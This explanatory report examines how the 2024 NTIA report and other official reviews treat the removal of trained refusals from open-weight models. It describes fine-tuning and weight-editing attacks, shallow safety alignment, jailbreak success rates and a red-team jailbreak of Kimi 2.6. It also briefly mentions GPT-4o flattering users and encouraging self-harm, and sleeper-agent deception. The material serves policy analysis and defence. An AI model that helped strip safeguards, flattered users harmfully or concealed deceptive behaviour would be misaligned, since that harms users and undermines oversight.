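# How government reviews of open-weight AI treat the removal of model safeguards

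## What are open weights, and how can a model's safeguards be removed?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, are available for anyone to download. Examples are Llama 4 from Meta, R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek and gpt-oss from OpenAI. People who have the weights can run the model on their own machines. They can also change it, for example by undoing the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Three official documents have addressed this since 2024: a report by a US government agency, an international scientific report, and a code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

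### Weights and access

Today's language models are neural networks, made of many layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a number attached, called a weight. Developers train the network by running examples through it, measuring its errors, and using an algorithm to adjust the weights and reduce those errors. This happens in stages, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training shapes the model's behaviour and needs less computing but a lot of human labour. For instance, people rate the model's answers, and further training adjusts the weights in a way that makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

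Most refusals come from post-training, but they are not stored separately from the model's knowledge. The same set of weights contains what a model has learned about chemistry and its tendency to refuse certain chemistry questions, so anyone who downloads the weights gets both.

Users of a closed model never touch the weights. They type into a chat page, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers send back an answer. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, code and training data are all public. Some companies that sell access to closed models also let customers fine-tune them, that is, train them further on a small set of new examples, while the company keeps the weights. An open-weight release goes further and hands over the file. (Most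 such releases are not "open source" in the usual software sense, because the developer keeps back the training code and data.)

A 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) describes three consequences of publishing a model's weights. People can customise the model in ways its developer never planned. The developer can no longer control users or see what they do with the model. Users can also run it on their own or rented computers, so a hospital or bank doesn't have to send its data to an AI company. This protects confidential records, but it also hides misuse.

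Publication is also hard to reverse. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that, as the NTIA noted, no single party controls. A hosting site can delete a model, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual misusers, but it doesn't affect copies that people have already saved. Large models are somewhat easier to take down because they tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent legal demands to remove them.

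### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around the model

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse harmful requests and through adversarial training, in which they write attacks and train the model to withstand them. They may also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

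Other safeguards operate outside the model. Filters check what users type and what the model answers. Staff and software watch for patterns of abuse, and the company can ask customers who they are or close their accounts. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this layering "defence-in-depth", because each measure is meant to catch what the others miss. For example, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that Anthropic found people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this because Claude runs on systems that the company oversees.

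Once a model's weights are public, anyone who runs it on their own computer can leave out the developer's filters, which are separate programs that the developer's server runs before or after the model. A developer can release filters along with the weights, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says such tools can be very valuable to release but are trivial to disable. The developer also can't monitor these users or ban their accounts, because it sees no traffic and they don't need an account.

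Trained refusals are part of the download, so a fresh copy of an open-weight model still declines many harmful requests. It continues to do so for the many users who have neither the skill nor the wish to change it. Filters and bans are ineffective from the day the model is released, but refusals become ineffective only when somebody removes them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, therefore slightly overstates the problem when he tells CBS News that with open weights the safeguards are "effectively meaningless".

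### How people remove trained refusals

One way to remove a model's safeguards is fine-tuning. Anyone who has the weights can continue training the model on examples in which it complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. Bengio and colleagues report in their 2025 update that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse even "unlearning", a family of techniques meant to suppress dangerous knowledge, not just make the model refuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, also cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data unintentionally weakened a model's safeguards.

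The other way is to edit the weights directly, changing the part of the model's internal calculation that produces refusals and leaving most of the rest alone. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, describes this as taking away the model's ability to say "no" and reports that it no longer requires a specialist.

Both methods cost far less than training a model because they start with one that is already trained. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and nearly all of what that money paid for remains after the refusals are removed. The NTIA expected the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of customising one to keep widening.

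There is a second, more technical reason, which Qi and Panda (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call shallow safety alignment. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To find out what safety training changed, researchers can compare these probabilities in the safety-trained model, P, with those in the base model, Q. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

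D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens x. It is zero where the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more. In safety-trained models, the divergence is large over the first few tokens of the answer and small after that, because the training has mostly taught the model to begin with a refusal. If the answer begins some other way, the rest is close to what the base model would have written, so a small change to the weights is enough to undo much of the safety training's effect.

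Qi and Panda also found that deeper safety training made models more resistant to some common attacks, and they designed a fine-tuning method that limits changes to the opening tokens. The method helps a company that runs a fine-tuning service, because the company chooses how models are fine-tuned, but anyone with a copy of the weights can use a different method. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on a different defence, still treats shallow alignment as an established fact, though it cites the 2024 work for this rather than a new survey of more recent models.

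The largest models are a partial exception to the low cost of removing safeguards. Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. They also observe that one person can make a modified version and share it with many others. Together, these points suggest that expertise matters less than hardware, because someone has to modify the model only once, but everyone who wants to use the result needs machines that can run it.

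### Tamper resistance

Researchers have tried to build refusals and knowledge gaps that keep working when someone deliberately alters a model's weights. How well a safeguard withstands such changes is called its tamper resistance. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), an early attempt, introduced a method intended to restrict knowledge useful for weapons and to preserve refusals in large language models (LLMs). The paper presented the method as the first to withstand the attacks its own team tried.

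Developers of defences against fine-tuning often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other teams attacked the models, according to Casper and colleagues, the best defences lasted several hundred steps of fine-tuning. (A step is one adjustment of the weights and may use several examples, so the two figures are not directly comparable.) Defences that survive longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost only tens of dollars.

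Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone can undo the safeguards of any model with enough fine-tuning on enough data. In their view, tamper resistance can only make removal more difficult, and they are not sure it can yet make removal difficult enough to matter.

### Jailbreaks of closed models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards without any change to the weights. Jailbreaks also work on closed models. Bengio and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with ten tries got past the safeguards of major models about half the time, and a crowd-sourced contest that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks. Open and closed models look fairly similar if judged only by whether a determined person can ever get a harmful answer from them.

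When someone jailbreaks a closed model, its provider can see the prompts, block the ones that work, retrain the model, ban the user or withdraw the model. After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. This was a fault rather than a jailbreak, but the remedy is the same. Casper and colleagues contrast this case with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which the company cannot recall.

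Removing safeguards also has a more lasting effect than a jailbreak, which has to work again in each new conversation and may fail once the provider notices it. A model with its refusals removed stays that way, and so does every copy of it.

People can jailbreak open-weight models too, and the provider can't then use the remedies it has for models it hosts itself. The security company Mindgard spent a week jailbreaking Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous material on weapons and attacks. Mindgard told Moonshot and, according to CBS News, had received no reply. Even if Moonshot had released a fix, it would have reached only the people who chose to install it.

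Fine-tuning services fall between open and closed access, because customers can alter a model that stays on the provider's servers. Researchers have used these services to weaken the refusals of closed models, as the NTIA acknowledged, but the provider can screen the customer's training data and shut down the altered model. Open weights can also make closed models less secure, because attackers can study an open-weight model in private and look for weaknesses that a similar closed model shares.

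### Removing a refusal and adding an ability

Removing a model's refusals gives users access to abilities the model already has. A model with too little knowledge of virology to help with a pathogen will then answer requests for that help, but badly. The harm that removal can cause therefore depends on the model's existing abilities, and improving those is a separate and usually harder task.

Before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI ran a tampering evaluation, a test of what a model will do after someone has tried to remove its safeguards by changing the weights. OpenAI also tried to add to the model's abilities. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes this "malicious fine-tuning", in which OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they assembled tasks related to creating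 threats and let the model browse the web during training. For cybersecurity, they had it solve hacking exercises. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of biological risk. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the result holds only for that model. A more capable model could produce a different result.

The distinction also explains why some developers filter training data. If the dangerous knowledge was never in the weights, removing the refusals doesn't expose it, and an attacker has to supply it. Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when developers leave out whole fields of science, and works poorly for simple tendencies such as toxic language. But in one experiment, a model that had learned nothing about biological threats could still answer questions about them when the researchers gave it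 a textbook or paper containing the answer.

Adding abilities to a model sometimes takes little data. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Because the method relies on a stronger model, it spreads existing abilities and does not directly advance the best of them. Still, it means that a test of a model as released can understate the abilities its users will soon have.

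### The three reviews

The NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, wrote its 2024 report under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The agency could recommend policy to the President but could not make rules. The International AI Safety Report came out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. It summarises evidence for policymakers but makes no policy recommendations. An independent team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes it, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 is for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Independent experts drafted it in a process run by the European Commission's AI Office. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that follows it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding law.

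## What did the 2024 NTIA report find about removing safeguards?

The NTIA studied open-weight models on President Biden's orders. In section 4.6 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), he wrote that publishing a model's weights can bring "substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards within the model", the only example of a security risk he gave there. He told the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of the NTIA, to consult the public and report within 270 days. The consultation had to cover the risks from people who fine-tune open-weight models or remove their safeguards, the benefits of such models for research, and possible ways to manage both.

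In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published in July, the NTIA accepted that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, but advised the government to monitor these models and not to restrict them yet. The executive order that had called for the report was revoked in January 2025, and a new order that month (Federal Register, 2025) told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any actions taken under the old one that conflicted with the new policy.

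### Which models the order covered

The order was about "dual-use foundation models", which the White House defined by four features:

- The developer trained the model on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns by predicting parts of the data, so nobody has to label the data first).
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, which here means roughly the same as weights.
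- It works in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or it "could be easily modified" to do so.

Such tasks include helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. The White House added that a model meets the definition even if it comes with technical safeguards against these uses. A developer therefore can't exempt a model by training it to refuse.

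Staff at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discussed the reasoning three days later in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). Paul Scharre wrote that training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, while modifying one often takes only a few hundred dollars' worth of further training. He wrote that companies' safeguards "can be easily trained away", and he thought this was why the definition includes models that someone could easily modify. His colleague Caleb Withers wrote that undoing built-in safeguards had so far been fairly trivial once the weights could be downloaded. He also complained that developers of downloadable models had not seriously discussed when a model's dangerous abilities would outweigh the benefits of releasing it.

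### What the NTIA asked, and what commenters answered

In February 2024, the NTIA asked for public comment in the Federal Register notice *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It asked whether there are effective safeguards for models whose weights are already widely available. It also asked whether anyone can regain control of weights released by accident or on purpose, or at least limit their use, and how much such methods cost and how reliable they are. Finally, it asked about preventing weights from spreading in the first place and whether sites that host models should accept ones that fail safety standards.

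The agency received 332 comments and held two public events, and the NTIA says its findings rest in large part on this feedback. Among the commenters who were worried about open weights, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave a concrete example. Evo is a biological model from the Arc Institute that works with DNA, RNA and proteins. Less than a month after its release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The Center concluded that when weights are public, a developer's decision to leave out dangerous abilities is "far from final". (The example shows how quickly users can add knowledge to a model. It doesn't show that anyone made Evo dangerous.)

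The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, wrote that releasing an open model is irreversible and that monitoring it afterwards is difficult. OpenAI described disrupting state-affiliated groups that were using ChatGPT for cyber operations, which it could do partly because it runs the model itself. The NTIA pointed out that this example also suggests such groups may use closed models even when open ones are available.

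The software company Databricks argued that the benefits of open models substantially outweigh the marginal risks, and that developers should be free to publish weights "even at the frontier level". GitHub, which hosts software projects, wrote that the available evidence didn't justify government restrictions. The software industry group BSA wanted the government to consider specific policies only as it came to understand the marginal risk better. Meta, which had published the Llama 2 models, asked for open models to be compared with closed models and older technologies. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted the comparison to include smaller models, because they carry similar risks and their spread would be much harder to control.

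In the passages the NTIA quotes, none of these defenders of openness denies that users can remove safeguards. The dispute was about how much this matters. If someone can get the same help from a search engine, a closed model or an older download, removing a new model's refusals adds little risk. The NTIA built its analysis around this added risk, which it called marginal risk.

### Stripping safeguards from a downloaded model

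Most of the NTIA report's findings on safeguards are in its *Public Safety* chapter. The agency wrote that people with direct access to a model's weights can remove safety features such as content filters, blocklists and prompt shields. Blocklists contain words, phrases and topics that the model may not produce. Prompt shields are meant to catch prompts designed to get around filters and blocklists.

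Removing a model's safeguards takes far less money and skill than training a new model, and people can share the altered version with others. In the NTIA's view, this limits the value of safeguards. Outsiders may have no way to know an altered model exists unless someone posts it publicly.

The main experimental evidence was a paper by Gade and colleagues (2023), which came out the day after the executive order. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 13B, a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, to remove its safety features. According to the NTIA, this cost less than $200 and the model retained its performance. The retained performance is as important as the low cost, because a model that no longer refuses is of little use to an attacker if it answers poorly.

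The $200 figure is for one model with 13 billion weights, near the lower end of the range the order covered, since the NTIA took "tens of billions" to mean at least 10 billion. Larger models cost more to fine-tune. The NTIA doesn't report how much skill or time the work took, or how Gade and colleagues measured refusals and performance.

The experiment also doesn't show how much harm the altered model could do. The NTIA judged that no model of the time, open or closed, gave people seeking such weapons more help than they could already find on the internet. On that view, Llama 2 without its refusals was not yet very dangerous, and the experiment mattered mainly as a warning about later models, which were arriving quickly. The NTIA noted that an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 already outperformed the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on several tests. Smaller models are cheaper to fine-tune,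 so the cost of altering a model of any given ability was probably falling.

The experiment also doesn't quite match the NTIA sentence it supports, which is about filters, blocklists and prompt shields. These usually run outside the model, so removing them doesn't require $200 of fine-tuning. Gade and colleagues instead removed refusals that Meta had trained into the weights.

The NTIA's conclusion is right for both filters and trained refusals, but the distinction matters for policy because a developer can do almost nothing to make users keep a filter switched on, while it may be able to make trained refusals harder to remove. The NTIA's wording obscures that possibility.

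The agency's other sources for this finding are weaker. Alongside Gade and colleagues, it cites a policy paper by Seger and colleagues (2023) and a 2005 article by Boulanger, which compares the security of open-source and proprietary software and predates today's language models by more than a decade. For the claim that people can fine-tune away safeguards and then share the model, the NTIA cites a news story about the 2023 leak of a Meta model and *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues. The leak is evidence that weights spread, but *Sleeper Agents* is about deceptive behaviour that survives safety training, not about users removing safeguards. The finding doesn't depend on these sources, because a single successful removal shows that removal is possible.

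### Are closed models harder to misuse?

The NTIA acknowledged that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, through jailbreaks or the provider's own fine-tuning service. It cited Zhan and colleagues (2023), researchers at the University of Illinois and Stanford, who used fine-tuning to remove protections from OpenAI's GPT-4. These protections came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training that uses people's ratings of answers.

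GPT-4 is a closed model, so Zhan and colleagues' result suggests that fine-tuning can undo trained refusals whether or not a model's weights are public. But the provider of a closed model controls the fine-tuning, so it can screen customers' data and mix in examples that promote safe behaviour. Meta could do neither with Llama 2 because users can fine-tune its public weights themselves. OpenAI could change its fine-tuning service in response to the paper, so the result describes that service in 2023 and may not hold later.

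The NTIA wrote that the protections available to providers "do not reliably work" on models with widely available weights. Its only source for this is a paper by Seger and colleagues that evaluates the risks and benefits of open release and looks at other ways to achieve the same goals. The agency cites no experiment, but the claim hardly needs one, because a provider can't screen data it never receives.

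The NTIA offers less support for its claim that direct access to the weights makes safeguards easier to get round than they are in closed models. It gives no source for the comparison. It reports what Gade and colleagues spent removing safeguards from an open model but gives no comparable figure for a closed one.

The NTIA is more cautious elsewhere in the same chapter. On cyberattacks, it says only that modifying an open model "may be more plausible" than getting past a closed model's safeguards. On weapons, it says that the difference in risk between jailbreaking future closed models and altering open ones is unclear, and that model size and user expertise could affect the difference.

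Whether jailbreaking or fine-tuning was easier in 2024 probably depended on the user. Someone with no technical training would likely have found it easier to copy a jailbreak into a chat page, while a skilled person who wanted a model to answer thousands of harmful questions without interruption would likely have found it easier to alter an open model.

The NTIA also wrote that open-weight models have "significantly fewer model-based safeguards" overall, again without a source. The wording is confusing because "model-based" suggests safeguards built into the model, but most of the safeguards that open-weight models lack are outside it.

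The agency also had evidence that attacks developed on open models work on closed ones. According to the NTIA, Seger and colleagues report that a method for jailbreaking Llama 2 also works on GPT-4 and Claude. The agency had cited related experiments by Zou and colleagues (2023) in its Federal Register notice. Their adversarial prompts, inputs designed to make a model misbehave, worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude as well as on several open models. One suggested explanation is that developers train on similar data.

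### Recalling published weights

The NTIA asked the public whether anyone can regain control of released weights, and concluded that a release "cannot feasibly be reversed". However, GitHub had said in its comment that most things people post online remain obscure, and that a model becomes widely available only if platforms and users spread it. Monitoring by platforms could therefore slow the spread of an altered model.

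Some developers also use licences to limit how people who download a model can use it and pass it on, but the NTIA noted that such terms can be hard to enforce. A licence is unlikely to deter someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards to commit a crime.

The remaining measures are those that developers can take before the public has the weights. They can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages so that problems have time to appear while access is still limited. Staged release takes time, and the NTIA quotes an estimate that substantial research on a model's effects in society needs weeks or months, and sometimes years.

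### Weakening dangerous knowledge before release

The NTIA thought one kind of technical safeguard "may work" for open weights, namely weakening a model's ability to produce dangerous information before publishing it. The agency mentioned tuning a model on "distinct objective functions", which are the scores that training tries to improve. A language model normally scores well by predicting text accurately. As a form of unlearning, a developer could, for example, add a second score that rewards the model for doing badly on questions about pathogens.

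The NTIA did not claim that this was a solution. It wrote that researchers had a limited understanding of how well different safeguards work, and that closed models might still turn out to have significantly better protection. It cited two papers, both only months old. Li and colleagues (2024) presented a benchmark, or standard test, for measuring the potential for malicious use, along with work on reducing it through unlearning. Lynch and colleagues (2024) set out eight methods for evaluating whether unlearning is robust. The agency's caution was reasonable, because researchers were still developing ways to test unlearning and could not yet say how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

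*Self-Destructing Models*, a 2023 paper by Henderson and colleagues, had the related aim of raising the cost of using foundation models for harmful purposes. The NTIA cites it only in an endnote to the term "prompt shields" and doesn't discuss its results. The paper would have fitted better here, because raising costs is a more realistic goal than making removal impossible. If a defence had made Gade and colleagues' attack a hundred times more expensive, the attack would still have cost less than $20,000. A criminal group could afford that, but most curious individuals would not pay it.

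Users can also put back what a developer has left out, as Evo illustrates. The NTIA mentions Evo in its discussion of biological design tools but doesn't connect it with unlearning. How serious this problem is depends largely on how hard the data is to obtain. The NTIA's possible measures include limiting access to datasets on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and this could protect a model whose developer has already removed the knowledge.

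### Other harms, and safeguards that users add

Some developers also try to reduce biased answers, and the NTIA warned that users can fine-tune this protection away too. They could then use the model in decisions about loans, health care or criminal sentences, with little oversight. US companies would still be subject to the same civil rights laws, whichever model they use. The agency wanted more research on whether open weights substantially change the risk of discrimination.

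People were already using open-weight image generators to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. The NTIA noted that closed providers can more easily prevent this by restricting prompts. But many of these open-weight models were too small to meet the order's definition, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has 860 million parameters, so the definition excluded some of the models for which missing safeguards had done the clearest damage.

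The NTIA treated loss of human control over AI as speculative. It noted that people can remove "superficial safeguards" from open models and give the models more permissions than their developers intended. It also judged that in 2024 AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own. The agency said the work was at too early a stage for it to discuss the risk in depth.

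People who can change a model can also make it safer. In the NTIA's example, a company that builds an online therapy chatbot on an open-weight model can add filters for harmful mental health content that the original developer, who had no particular use in mind, might never have considered. The agency also said that accidental security flaws in products that use open-weight models are easier to prevent than deliberate misuse, because the company running the model wants to prevent them.

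## Why did the NTIA advise against restricting open weights?

In July 2024, the NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict open-weight models "at this time", although it accepted that users can strip their safeguards and that nobody can recall the weights after release. People who want to do harm already have search engines, closed models and older open-weight models, so the agency wanted evidence that new open weights would add to the harm. It did not think the ease of removing safeguards was enough to show this. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, and also too little to rule them out for the future.

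### The marginal-risk test

The comparison came from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which defined marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or existing technologies such as web search. The paper looked at seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed this added risk. Its 25 authors included academics from Princeton and Stanford and staff of Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. But the framework also appealed to people worried about open weights. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security cited it, and the NTIA found that commenters generally thought it appropriate.

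The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk from dual-use foundation models with widely available weights differs in size from the risk from closed ones.
- The risk is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the executive order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- The risk comes from models that developers have yet to release, and goes beyond the risk from weights that are already widely available.

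The same conditions applied to benefits. Kapoor and colleagues' definition doesn't mention weights that are already public. The NTIA added a comparison with those weights because a restriction works best on unreleased models, and said the comparison matters mainly for policies that restrict publication. It also warned that the test doesn't make it wise to release an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist.

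### Applying the test to removable refusals

Gade and colleagues removed Llama 2's refusals for less than $200. If a developer publishes a model that refuses to help with weapons, someone might be able to remove its refusals just as cheaply.

The ability to remove safeguards matters most when open models are compared with closed ones, whose providers can watch for misuse and respond to it. The added risk depends on how much more a person could get from an open model than from jailbreaking a closed one. The NTIA called this difference unclear for weapons. It also described US open models as less powerful than proprietary ones at the time, so a partly successful jailbreak of a stronger closed model might have helped an attacker more than unlimited use of a weaker open one. Nobody had measured the difference well enough to know.

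The comparison with other technology depends on the model's abilities. A search engine has no refusals to remove, so a model with its refusals removed adds risk only if its answers are more useful than what people can find online. The NTIA wrote that no current model met that standard for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it gave little evidence for this. The sentence's only endnote cites a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. On the same page, the agency says it "remains unclear" how the information from open models compares with that from closed models and search engines, and cites a 2024 RAND Corporation study.

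The NTIA had other reasons to doubt that open models would add much risk. Information may not be the main obstacle to making a weapon, because a person also needs laboratory equipment and the skill to use it. Criminals can already get free hacking tools and may not want to spend time adapting a language model for cyberattacks. The agency mentioned a news report that Llama 2 may have helped attackers steal employees' login details, but still judged the marginal risk uncertain.

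The NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk smaller AI models pose. Read strictly, this condition excludes any harm that small models cause as easily as large ones. It would therefore exclude the sexual images that people were making with small open-weight generators, although the agency still discussed them.

The comparison with weights already released also depends on what the models can do. Blocking a new model protects very little if people can already download and alter one that is about as capable. People can remove the refusals from either model, so the new one adds risk only if it can do something harmful that the older ones can't.

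A weakness of this part of the test is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If every new model increased some risk by 10 per cent over the last, no single release would look alarming, but after ten releases the risk would be about 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls reliance on such comparisons for open weights "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". The paper says that comparing a new model with existing ones can be valuable but shouldn't be the only test, because developers can't withdraw open weights if the total risk becomes too high. The NTIA's warning about releasing unsafe models reflects a similar concern, although the agency didn't give a fixed baseline.

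Removable refusals have benefits, which also count under the test. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who used models without safety filters to simulate how people behave online, including toxic speech. Most closed models would have suppressed these outputs. Open weights also let people other than the original developer decide what a model may say. A rule against publishing models with removable refusals would therefore stop some legitimate work.

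Support for the marginal-risk test grew faster than the measurements needed to apply it. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that policymakers should use the test to judge the risks of openness. But in 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear how much risk open-weight models would add compared with closed ones.

### Restricting, monitoring or promoting open weights

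The NTIA compared three policies: restricting weights, monitoring the field while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a web version of this part of the NTIA's report, cites comments and other sources for many of its arguments in its notes.

Restrictions could include a ban on publishing certain classes of weights, export controls, staged release, licences for firms that receive the weights, or government approval of a developer's licence terms. Supporters argued that restrictions would make it harder for malicious people to build on a model, such as one trained on biological data, and for rival states to use American models in their own research. The evidence for the biological example was incomplete. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which the NTIA cites, said that none of the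 small studies so far had tested how much a model deliberately trained on virology papers would help someone develop a weapon.

The NTIA's first argument against restriction was that open weights help research. EleutherAI, a non-profit that develops open models, commented that open weights let far more people work on safety than the few at industry laboratories. The Center for Democracy & Technology mentioned researchers who used one model's public weights to cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning by a factor of ten. The same saving presumably helps people who want to remove refusals through fine-tuning. The NTIA also feared that investment and talent would move to countries with looser rules, and noted that a US restriction would not remove the risk if other countries kept publishing capable models.

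A restriction might also be unconstitutional. The Abundance Institute, a policy group, argued that weights communicate information to a computer, as software does, and that the First Amendment therefore protects people who publish them. The NTIA also cited an article by Rozenshtein, who argues that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. The agency did not try to resolve the dispute.

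Monitoring would give the government time to hire experts and learn how to respond, while businesses and researchers kept the benefits of open models. Officials could then address specific risks rather than a whole class of technology. But monitoring costs money, burdens companies (especially small ones) and could expose trade secrets. The NTIA admitted that a badly run programme might cost a lot without reducing the risks much.

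The government could promote openness by leaving developers alone, or by supporting them through subsidies and purchasing rules. This would impose the least regulation, and it might help academics regain ground lost to private companies. But officials would learn less about new risks, and a model that created new biological or cyber threats could reach anyone "from foreign nations to amateur technologists". A hands-off policy would also leave safety largely to industry. The NTIA gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk frameworks as examples the industry could build on, but both companies kept the weights of their leading models private, so they are awkward examples for developers who publish theirs.

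The NTIA chose monitoring and left restriction as an option for later. It also wanted the government to keep encouraging openness, for example with subsidies such as the National AI Research Resource, a proposed programme to give researchers computing power. Its comparison of policies refers to removable safeguards only indirectly, in the argument that restrictions would limit what malicious people can do to a model.

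### Collecting evidence

The NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds and act when a risk became serious enough. It acknowledged that the government didn't yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

The NTIA wanted much of the evidence to come from closed models. It recommended that the government encourage audits of the most capable closed models, and require audits where it had the legal authority, because the abilities of these models tend to appear later in open-weight models. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing AI, already planned to test leading models before and after release.

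The NTIA said the government should set criteria for which open-weight dual-use foundation models need testing before publication, and make the results public as far as possible. It said testers should consider the full range of uses, from the developer's own service to hosting sites and businesses, but did not say they should first try to remove the model's refusals. This omission is significant because the executive order also covered models that users could easily modify to show dangerous abilities.

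The NTIA also asked for research on technical and non-technical ways to reduce the risks of open weights, supported by grants or free computing time. It named interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and other approaches researchers might identify. It didn't mention tamper resistance here, although earlier in the report it had suggested that weakening a model's dangerous knowledge before release might work.

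Finally, the NTIA said the government should keep a list of possible harms, including unlikely ones, from future open models. For each harm, officials would choose indicators to watch, a threshold for each indicator, and possible responses. The NTIA left the thresholds for later, and Tse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there were still none specific to open-weight models. They argue that such models need a different margin of safety because publishing the weights rules out most of the measures a provider could otherwise apply while a model is in use.

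### The policymaking runway

When evaluating this evidence, officials would track what the NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. If a closed model turned out to be dangerously good at some task, the government would have that long to decide what to do before anyone could download a model with the same ability. After that, the government might never be able to remove the ability from circulation.

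In early 2024, commenters disagreed about how long open models took to catch up with leading closed models. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, estimated about a year and a half, and the company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, argued that the gap was shrinking. It said an open model had taken about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, while Meta's Llama 2 had rivalled GPT-3.5 after eight months. Meta thought no general estimate was possible, and EleutherAI said the progress of open models depended mainly on funding, which could disappear.

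Even the longer estimates leave the government little time to act. The NTIA had 270 days (about nine months) to consult the public and write its report, slightly longer than the eight months in Stability AI's example. Passing a law and setting up an office to enforce it would take more time. The plan therefore depends on officials having thresholds and legal powers ready before a dangerous capability appears.

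Because safeguards can be removed, officials have slightly less time to prepare between a capability appearing in closed models and its reaching open ones. If an open-weight model has a dangerous ability but refuses to use it, someone may remove the refusals within days, so officials should treat the release date as their deadline. They also get this time only if closed models reach each capability first. The NTIA wanted the government to watch for open models about to catch up with closed ones or overtake them.

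### Which models to watch, and when to act

The NTIA thought that counting parameters was too crude a way to decide which models deserve attention. It listed ten factors for officials to consider:

1. the number of parameters
2. the computing resources used in training
3. the training data, including its quality and how hard it would be to reproduce
4. the model's architecture and training methods
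5. the range of tasks it can perform
6. specific uses that could cause harm
7. how many people and systems use it or feel its effects
8. its ability to do things it was not explicitly trained to do
9. its measured performance on particular tasks
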